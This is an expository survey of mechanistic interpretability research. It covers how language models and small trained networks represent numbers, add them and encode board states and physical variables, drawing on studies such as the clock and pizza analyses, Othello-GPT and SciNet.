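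The circular representation of months reflects both the repeating seasons and the human choice to divide the year into twelve months. The seven-day week is entirely a convention. Networks can learn both cycles from text in the same way, so we can't tell from the shape of a representation whether it reflects the world or a human choice.

### How the models add

In each transformer layer, attention copies information from one token's activation to another's, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's activation separately. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied how attention and MLPs contribute to sums in a version of GPT-2 trained further on addition. For 15 + 93, some of these components favoured numbers near 108, while others favoured even numbers or numbers ending in 8. The researchers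 described these preferences as waves across the possible answers, and the sum of the five strongest waves peaked at 108.

The two kinds of information came from different parts of the model. When Zhou and colleagues removed the slow waves from the MLPs, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 36 per cent. The model still got the last digit right but was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100. When they removed the fast waves from attention, accuracy fell to 78 per cent, and the errors were smaller than 6.

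The waves came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. The same network trained only on addition developed none and reached 94 per cent accuracy. A smaller version trained the same way reached 54 per cent, or 100 per cent when the researchers gave it number embeddings from a model trained on text.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion weights and proposed a more specific method. They describe each number's activation as a helix with nine coordinates. One is the number itself, and the other eight give its positions on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In their account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles, as researchers had earlier proposed for small networks trained on modular addition. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216° and 324°. Their sum,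 540°, is equivalent to 180°, which gives a last digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum, 342°, gives 95.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran one of the models, GPT-J, on a sum with a wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the real activation, which is strong evidence that the helix captures most of what the model uses for addition. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did less well than a general-purpose summary of the activations. They also included the circle with period 100 partly because people use base 10, so the evidence for that circle is less independent than it looks.

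Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons and concluded instead that models rely on a "bag of heuristics". When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some answers, and together they give 158 the highest score.

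Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such rules. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. The effect on other problems was smaller. They acknowledge that people defined the categories of rules. A neuron counted as following a rule if its overlap with that rule was more than 60 per cent.

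Anthropic found two paths that Claude uses for addition, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. These fall somewhere in between. The last digit seems to come from a memorised table. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates features for answers ending in 5.

These accounts agree on more than their titles suggest, because the same neurons could fit both. A neuron that follows the period-10 wave and peaks at 5 will be active for sums ending in 5, so it looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves. When they replaced the real inputs with these descriptions, the neurons performed about 75 per cent as well.

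But the accounts conflict over what attention and the MLPs do. Zhou and colleagues found that attention does most of the calculation of remainders, whereas the other two papers found that the MLPs do most of the calculation and attention mainly moves the numbers to where they are needed. The findings may differ because only Zhou and colleagues' main model had extra training on addition.

The other conflict is about whether there is a single general method. Adding angles requires a step equivalent to

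cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b,

and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate that step in the model. A large enough collection of separate rules could produce the same angles for the numbers they tested. The evidence for circular encodings is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any one method of adding them. Stronger models may also add differently, because the models in these detailed studies are small by current standards.

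### Comparison with column addition

Someone adding 36 and 59 on paper has to add the units before the tens, in case there is a carry. Claude's two paths work in parallel. If one path estimates the sum at about 92 and the other finds that it ends in 5, the answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. A person might check a sum this way, but schools don't teach it as a way of adding.

A model's mistakes aren't enough to identify its method. Zhou and colleagues found that all or nearly all of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2's addition errors were multiples of 10, and took this as a sign that these models use similar waves. But a child who forgets to carry a 1 is also off by exactly 10.

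The model's own explanation is no better as evidence. Claude described the school method, and Anthropic suggests this is because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written. It had no such guide to the calculation inside the network, so it had to develop a working method during training.

Training might favour circles over a single magnitude because circles tolerate small errors better. Levy and Geva point out that an error of 1 per cent turns a magnitude of 120 into about 121, which is a wrong answer, while the same error in a digit's position on its circle is too small to change the digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark make a similar comparison between written digits and a slide rule. Decimal digits are useful to people partly because they stay exact when each symbol is slightly unclear, and they may be useful to a network for the same reason.

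This supports the view that networks learn human conventions that are present in their training data. Base 10 reaches the activations through the text and the tokenizer, and in Fu and colleagues' experiments, changing the base changed the periods. But a researcher who looked only for a neuron for each digit, or for the steps of column addition, could easily miss what a model had learned about base 10.

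## When a network devises its own method, is it one that mathematicians recognise?

Language models learn base 10 from text that people wrote. To see what a network does without that guidance, researchers train small networks on mathematical tasks with only questions and answers as data. The most popular task is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in a single input shows that 5 comes after 4.

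### Adding numbers by adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They gave it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. The network soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. It learned to answer those too only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

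By then the network was placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. With a modulus of 7, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their angles add up to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle as coordinates, (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. If a and b now stand for the two angles, the coordinates of the sum are

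cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b,

which gives (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer, at angle c, by cos(a + b − c). This score is highest when c equals a + b, and the last layer can compute it as a weighted sum of the two coordinates.

On one circle, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.62, which is a narrow lead. The network therefore uses several circles, on which consecutive numbers are one step apart, two steps apart and so on. For 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, the scores are:

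| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step apart | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Two steps apart | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Three steps apart | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each circle favours some wrong answers, but these differ from circle to circle, so the errors cancel out. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares this to a majority vote. Nanda and colleagues' network used five of the 56 possible circles.

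The evidence for this account is unusually good. As the inputs ran from 0 to 112, the responses of every part of the network rose and fell in waves at the same few frequencies. The last layer uses ten directions in the neurons' activations, two for each circle. Nanda and colleagues found that these directions carried the values of cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), which accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation along each one. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step in a language model.

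The results of interventions were consistent with this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70 per cent. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

The network also developed the method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its accuracy on the test pairs was still low. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never learned to generalise.

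*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a very different kind of network, an image generator that does modular addition on pictures. It too combines waves using the trigonometric identities.

### The clock and the pizza

We use the same method to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1, so Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call it the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They found that some networks do modular addition another way, which they call the pizza.

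The pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two positions instead of adding the angles. With a modulus of 7, the pairs that add up to 2 are 0 and 2, 1 and 1, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each of the seven answers has its own line, so the lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. To get the answer, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on.

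The clock has to multiply cosines and sines, which is awkward for a network built from weighted sums and max(0, ·). The pizza needs only averages and absolute values, and |x| is max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The pizza's weakness is that all its lines meet in the centre. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, where the lines are well separated, but the midpoint of 3 and 6 is only 0.22 away. A network using the pizza should therefore be less confident when the two inputs are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, while one using the clock should be equally confident about every pair.

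Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both learned the task perfectly. In the second network, confidence depended on the distance between the inputs, and when the researchers isolated one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. One circle alone solved 33 per cent of the problems, three circles solved 91 per cent and all six solved 100 per cent. The extra circles helped with pairs of inputs that were nearly opposite each other on the first ones.

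They then trained many networks with attention set at levels between these extremes. The networks switched from the pizza to the clock fairly abruptly, and wider networks switched at a higher level of attention. So a design detail can change the method a network learns, even with the same data and perfect accuracy either way.

A less well-known but more troubling result from the same experiments is that only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that had mastered the task arranged the numbers in clean circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The famous explanations come from networks with clean circles. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. Their test for circles was strict and would reject a network that mixed two circles together, so some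 of the networks that failed it may be less strange than they look.

### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition is an example of what mathematicians call a group, roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another example is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Doing one shuffle after another is equivalent to some single shuffle, and the network's task is to work out which one. Unlike in addition, the order of the shuffles matters.

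*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the clock to explain networks trained on this task. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. They call this assignment a representation, but the word has a different meaning in interpretability. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and multiplying them adds their angles. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

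The strongest evidence came from the network's outputs. A group has a limited number of basic representations, called irreducible because they can't be split into smaller ones. Just two of these accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the network's scores for all 120 answers. The mathematics of these representations was more than a century old, but Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of the algorithm.

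In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the network checks simpler conditions, such as whether the card that starts in position 1 ends up in position 5.

A neuron can test by addition whether the card that starts in position 1 (card 1) ends up in position 5. It gives the first shuffle a value based on where card 1 goes: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for positions 1 to 5. It gives the second shuffle a value based on which position's card moves to position 5: −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for positions 1 to 5. The total is 0 only when card 1 ends up in position 5. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 1 to position 2, for a value of 2. If the second shuffle moves the card in position 2 to position 5, its value is −2 and the total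 is 0. If it moves the card in position 4 there instead, its value is 2 and the total is 4. Because max(0, ·) turns negative totals into 0, another neuron has to do the same calculation with all the signs reversed. The results of 25 such tests, one for each card and position, identify the combined shuffle.

All the shuffles that send card 1 to position 5 form a coset, a block of a group whose members share some property. Stander and colleagues examined 228 networks trained on shuffles of five or six objects, and over 99 per cent of the neurons had values that depended at least partly on cosets, most of them almost entirely. The researchers also predicted that reversing the signs of the values for both shuffles would make no difference, because totals of 0 stay at 0, but that reversing the signs for only one would ruin the calculation. Accuracy was 100 per cent when they reversed both and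 0 per cent when they reversed only one.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, ran the same interventions on a network that couldn't have been using the coset method as described, and the results pointed the same way. So although an intervention can refute an explanation, a successful one may be consistent with several.

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had seen part of the structure. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described rearrange a small set of points. For shuffles of four cards, for example, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle rotates or reflects the tetrahedron onto itself. A neuron that tracks one corner has the same value for every shuffle that sends the corner to the same place, and those shuffles form a coset.

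This account also explains why networks learn one of the basic representations for five cards much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The first needs a set of only 5 points, and so at least 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 points and at least 100.

To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should make such a proof shorter. For 45 of the 100 networks they trained on shuffles of five cards, they could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy in about a third of the time it took to test every pair. They could guarantee nothing using the coset explanation alone. Many of the remaining networks deviated from the new explanation in ways the researchers could identify, and they claimed to understand only about half of them.

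### A Chinese remainder theorem for approximate clues

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to unify these findings. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which 375 can be recovered from its remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13. A network adding modulo 91 (7 × 13) could likewise add the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 separately, and the two results together would identify the answer.

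Researchers usually choose a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which can't be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate clues. Suppose a neuron's response is a wave with 11 peaks. If the modulus is 66, the peaks are exactly 6 apart, and the neuron picks out numbers with a particular remainder on division by 6. If the modulus is 67, the peaks are about 6.09 apart, so the numbers it picks out fit this pattern only roughly. They call such a set an approximate coset. Each clue leaves many possible answers, but combining clues from a few different frequencies narrows them to one.

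Their mathematics predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in clock, pizza and simpler networks. One exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no learned table of inputs, which uses every available frequency. The researchers could also replace the neurons with ideal waves in networks of up to four layers without reducing accuracy. When the modulus was 66, networks preferred frequencies that divide it exactly, as they should if they are using something like the Chinese remainder theorem.

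This account is convincing as a general description, but it is general because it leaves out how a network produces each clue. The clock and the pizza can both fit it, much as two programs can use different code for the same algorithm.

Many of the same researchers go further in a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They conclude that the supposed clock and pizza networks are nearly identical. In both, the values that enter the first layer of neurons are mixtures of cos a + cos b and sin a + sin b, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. The researchers found this in hundreds of networks, and also in Zhong and colleagues' own clock network. A third design, which gives each input its own weights, keeps cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b separate. They regard the pizza as a flattened version of this arrangement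 and conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur in practice.

That last conclusion conflicts less with Nanda and colleagues' evidence than it seems. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the values before the neurons apply max(0, ·), whereas the strongest evidence for cos(a + b) comes from the activations afterwards. A network could represent the midpoint before this step and the coordinates of the sum after it.

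Zhong and colleagues' test may also have misled people about how common the clock is. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks with several different learning rules, and all of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the test, compared with 0.85 for the original clock network and 0.17 for the pizza network. But these networks have separate weights for the two inputs. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' experiments, networks with that design kept the inputs separate, and their confidence hardly depended on the distance between the inputs. The test would therefore classify them as clocks whether or not they added angles.

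Researchers now largely agree that these networks represent numbers as waves and combine clues from several frequencies. They still disagree about the steps in between, and the extension of the Chinese remainder account to all groups is only a conjecture. Theory partly supports what they agree on. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a two-layer network trained on every pair of elements from any finite group, each neuron almost certainly settles on one irreducible representation (or a mirror-image pair), which for modular addition means one frequency. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying max(0, ·). The result doesn't extend to all networks, since *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron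 may never settle on a single frequency.

For modular addition, He et al. showed that a neuron nearly always settles on the frequency that is strongest in its random starting weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that for groups in general, researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it. Someone who has fully decoded one network therefore knows what kind of structure to look for in the next, but not which particular frequencies or representations it will use.

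### A board described from the player's side

Board games can test whether a network represents something that is obvious to people but that it never sees. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board and flip their opponent's. They gave the network only lists of moves, but found that its activations contained the state of the board. When they edited this state, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

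A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was wrong over 20 per cent of the time, while a more complicated probe was wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The network seemed to encode the board in a way that no weighted sum could read. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly.

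The choice of labels matters so much because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black if m × p is 1 and white if it is −1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it can recover m but can't multiply m by p. Because the players take turns, "mine" means black about half the time and white the other half, so m gives a linear probe for colour hardly any help.

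The network's convention is arguably better than ours for this task because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that describes the board from the mover's side has to learn them only once. Colours are more convenient for a person watching a game because each player keeps the same colour throughout. The network encoded entirely familiar content, but the researchers nearly missed how simply it did so because they had assumed the wrong convention.

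### Shapes predicted in advance and found by surprise

In most of these cases, researchers found a pattern first and worked out the mathematics afterwards, but in 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues worked out the mathematics first. They trained transformers on symbols from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and produces symbols with probabilities that depend on the states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to track how likely each hidden state is.

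Suppose a machine has three states, all equally likely at first, and it emits a symbol that has a probability of 0.8 in the first state and 0.1 in each of the others. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the symbol should give the three states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and then adjust these for the chance that the machine has changed state. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. For one of the processes in the study, the points an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

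The researchers could calculate this fractal from the process alone, before training any network. They then found it in the residual stream with a linear map, and the match improved during training. Such a detailed shape would be unlikely to appear by accident. However, a linear map is a kind of probe, so it doesn't show how later layers use the information.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a different shape when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, although it receives tokens instead of single characters. The activations for successive counts lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart, and a separate direction for each count, which would take up far more dimensions.

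To detect the end of a line, attention heads rotate this curve so that it lines up with a similar one for the line's width. The model can then compare the remaining space with the length of the next word, much as a typist would. People wrote the text and chose its width, but the text doesn't explain how to count characters, and the model devised the geometry itself.

### Did researchers choose the easy cases?

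Only people who knew the right mathematics, or were willing to learn it, could understand these methods. Nanda and colleagues used Fourier analysis to find the waves. Stander and colleagues first noticed that one neuron's values fell into neat clusters, and could identify what the clusters meant only because mathematicians had already listed all 156 subgroups of the group of five-card shuffles. Knowing the mathematics wasn't always enough, since two capable groups studied the same kind of network and reached different conclusions. In the Chinese remainder account, the researchers had to loosen the definition of a coset before it fitted, so the method is better described as translatable into familiar mathematics than as familiar itself.

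A sceptic can object that researchers choose tasks with elegant solutions and publish the networks they manage to explain. Stander and colleagues partly concede this. They say such projects succeeded largely because the networks developed circuits that clearly matched the structure of the task, and they warn that real models will be harder to interpret, because few tasks have been studied so thoroughly and researchers can rarely test every possible input.

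There are some good replies to the objection that researchers publish only the tidy networks. He and colleagues derived the waves from the training process, so selective publication can't explain them. Shai and colleagues specified in advance the shape they expected to find. Researchers have also reported some failures. Zhong and colleagues reported how many of their networks lacked clean circles, and Wu and colleagues reported how many they couldn't explain. The proof method is especially useful here because it scores every network, including those that are hard to explain.

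But these replies better answer the objection that researchers chose convenient networks than the objection that they chose convenient tasks. Groups have an exact structure that mathematicians have studied for two centuries, and a network that solves a group task perfectly has to respect that structure somehow. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a photograph look like a dog. The evidence therefore gives us good reason to expect recognisable methods when a task has a compact mathematical solution, and much less reason when it doesn't.

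## Do networks trained on physical data find the physicist's variables?

Physics lies between group theory, where the structure is exact, and photographs of dogs, which no formula describes. A few short equations govern the motion of a pendulum or a planet, and a network trained on simulations of that motion is given no text. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physics Steering* that text already contains the concepts people use, so it is not very surprising that language models learn them. Numerical data contain physical concepts only indirectly, through the rules that produced the numbers.

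We also know which variables a physicist would use, because the experimenter wrote the equations behind the simulation. Comparing models of molecules and materials showed that their representations converge, but not whether they converge on a chemist's concepts. With a simulated pendulum, researchers can check directly whether a network represents the angle.

The data partly reflect human choices, which matter a great deal. Someone decides to record positions instead of energies, and picks the axes and the time between measurements.

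### SciNet and the sun-centred angles

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a network based on a simplified picture of how physicists work. An encoder compresses observations into a few numbers, held in "latent" neurons. A decoder then receives only those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time. Because all the decoder's information about the pendulum comes through these few neurons, there is very little to interpret.

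For a pendulum that gradually loses energy, the encoder received 50 positions and had three latent neurons. One came to store the frequency, another the damping, and the third stayed at zero. For two colliding particles, the encoder had a single latent neuron, which came to store their total angular momentum.

The training method pushed the latent neurons to be statistically independent, and the frequency and damping also varied independently in the data. Iten and colleagues stress that this pressure is a human choice, not a property of the pendulum. Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone can't identify the true variables, so the network and its training must also have contributed to the tidy result.

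The most famous experiment constrained SciNet differently. The network received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. Iten and colleagues allowed it to update its two latent numbers only by adding a fixed amount to each one every week. Mars's direction from Earth does not change that steadily, because Mars usually drifts one way across the stars but sometimes turns back for a couple of months. SciNet learned to store combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, the viewpoint Copernicus adopted.

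The restriction largely determines this answer. The simulation assumed circular orbits, so Earth's angle around the Sun grows by about 6.9° a week and Mars's by about 3.7°. Both angles satisfy the restriction, but the direction of Mars from Earth does not. The sum of the two angles also satisfies it, growing by a steady 10.6° a week, as does their difference, which grows by 3.2°. The restriction therefore permits mixtures of the two angles as well as the angles themselves, and SciNet stored mixtures. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, a 2024 paper that repeated the set-up, also found mixtures.

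The switch to a sun-centred view is also a slightly smaller step than it sounds. The Sun's direction from Earth is always opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun, so one of the two sun-centred angles was already in the data, offset by half a turn. Only the angle for Mars was new. Still, nobody gave SciNet that angle, and a linear probe could recover it.

### The right number of variables for a double pendulum

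Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, gave a network videos, which are much rawer data. A frame of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours contains 49,152 numbers, but the state of a swinging pendulum can be described with only two, its angle and angular velocity. A double pendulum, which has a second arm hanging from the first, requires four.

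The researchers first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. They then estimated how many independent variables its activations contained by treating each set of activations as a point and counting its neighbours. Doubling the search radius around a point finds about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a line, four times as many if they lie on a surface, and 16 times as many if they fill four dimensions.

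According to Advanced Science News' *Artificial physicist to unravel the laws of nature*, the estimates were 2.05 for a single pendulum, 4.71 for a double one and 5.34 for a double pendulum with elastic arms. The correct numbers are 2, 4 and 6. Rounding to the nearest whole number would have made the last two estimates 5, but Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Getting the right numbers therefore depended partly on physics the researchers already knew.

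Next they trained a second network to compress the activations into exactly four neurons, and tried to work out what those neurons represented. Cosmos, a science magazine, reports that two of them correlated with the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no match. Hod Lipson, the senior researcher, told ScienceAlert that each time they restarted the program, it found different variables but the same number of them.

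We should expect this mathematically, because any smooth, reversible change of variables preserves their number, and nothing in this training favoured one set over another. Iten and colleagues had a similar result with quantum systems. SciNet's errors dropped sharply once it had two latent neurons for the simplest kind of quantum state and six for a pair of them, the same numbers that quantum theory needs. From this they could infer how many quantities mattered but not which ones.

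Columbia Engineering (2022) announced the pendulum result under the headline "Columbia Engineering Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics", which overstates the finding. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate familiar quantities from the four unidentified variables. It recovered the arms' angles to within about 10° and gave rougher estimates of their velocities. The four variables therefore contained much of the same information as the familiar quantities, encoded in a different way.

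A variable that matches no known quantity can still help to reveal one. Suppose one neuron stores an angle and another stores the angular velocity plus a large multiple of the angle's cube. The second neuron may correlate only weakly with the velocity, but anyone who has both numbers can recover the velocity by subtracting the cubic term.

*Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, a 2024 follow-up, found that adding a constraint that favours smooth variables helps. Without it, the learned variables often jumped abruptly as a pendulum swung smoothly, whereas with it they changed smoothly too. This constraint is far more general than telling the network to find the pendulum's angle, but many different sets of variables could still satisfy it.

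### Which method does a transformer use for a spring?

A network given the physicist's variables might still use them in an unfamiliar way. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) asked whether transformers use methods people know or "alien physics". They trained small transformers on the motion of a mass on a spring without friction. Each transformer was given a series of positions and velocities and had to predict the next pair. The spring's frequency, ω, and the time between measurements, Δt, varied from one series to the next, so the transformer had to infer whatever it needed about them.

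The researchers considered three methods that people use to solve such problems on computers. Suppose that ω is 1, Δt is 0.5, and the mass is at position 1 with velocity 0. A Taylor expansion starts from the current state and adds smaller and smaller corrections. The first correction gives (1, −0.5), the second (0.875, −0.5) and the third (0.875, −0.479). A linear multistep method instead combines several earlier states and their rates of change. The third method, the matrix exponential, multiplies the current state by one table of four numbers and gives the exact answer:

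new position = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

new velocity = −ωx sin(ωΔt) + v cos(ωΔt).

Here that is (0.878, −0.479). Each method needs different intermediate numbers, so the researchers looked for those numbers in the activations.

They tested whether a probe can read the intermediate number, whether models that encode it better also predict better, whether it accounts for most of the variation in some part of the activations, and whether changing it alters the output as expected. They had developed these four tests on the simpler task of predicting y from x when y = wx.

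The simpler task shows why all this is necessary. Given that x = 2 produces y = 6, a network must predict y for x = 10. One network might divide 6 by 2 to get w = 3, then multiply by 10. Another might calculate that 10 is five times 2 and multiply 6 by 5. Both get 30, but only the first calculates w. Some of the trained models stored w squared, and when the researchers edited that value to make w equal 0.5, both 0.5 and −0.5 showed up in the outputs. The edit worked fully in only 4 of 25 models and failed in 16.

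For the spring, probes found the intermediate values of all three methods. Those of the matrix exponential were the clearest and the most strongly linked to how well a model predicted. From this and their causal tests, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the transformers use the matrix exponential.

I would be wrong to read this as proof that nothing alien is going on.

The researchers tested only known methods, so they could have ruled one out but couldn't have discovered a new one. All three sets of intermediate numbers also depend on ω and Δt, so activations that contain one set will contain much information about the others.

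The winning method is close to what a physicist would do, because the four numbers in its table are the coefficients of the textbook solution. But a network could also find these numbers without working out a frequency, by comparing earlier states with the states that followed.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force?

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and later that century Isaac Newton explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits would make the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 when predictions are exactly right and 0 when they are no better than guessing the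 average.)

Vafa and colleagues then studied how the model learned new tasks from a little data. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some rules over others when several fit the data. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's variables should favour rules based on them. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of a planet's position, velocity and mass, and trained a copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

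They also trained the model to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true values. It did badly, although a simple method that was given the planets' true states did well. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the force law behind the model's predictions. Five samples produced five different laws, all of them absurd. One was

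F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)),

where m₁ is one of the masses. In this "law" the force doesn't depend on distance at all.

The failure is real, even though a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path and so can't be worked out from it. The researchers removed the effect of mass within our solar system by rescaling the forces, and in the larger test they gave the model two true force values for every system. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the model contains five laws, since symbolic regression will find some formula for any set of poor predictions.

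This test measured behaviour without examining the activations, so its result doesn't depend on guessing the network's conventions, unlike the results of probing Othello-GPT. But a network can represent a variable and still not rely on it when learning something new. Othello-GPT represented the board, for example, but when Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on their own Othello transformer, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike on new tasks, while an untrained one scored 0.71.

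Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the problem lay in how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary token, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its embedding in the published model with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a model that represents position this poorly can't work out distances, let alone forces. This may go too far, because the model predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have contained accurate information about them in some form, perhaps in later layers.

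They then trained new transformers on simpler data, with one planet per system and coordinates given as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the transformers would learn to cope with their own small errors. Finally, they varied how many past positions a transformer could see, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the quantities that define the ellipse:

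| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation explains the first row. Suppose a planet moving in a circle of radius 1 is seen at (0.980, −0.199) and, one time step later, at (1, 0). If it kept going in a straight line, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the Sun at (0, 0), changing its position by (−0.040, 0) over the next time step, so it arrives at (0.980, 0.199), back on the circle. A network given only the first two positions has to compute the pull of gravity, or something equivalent, to make this correction.

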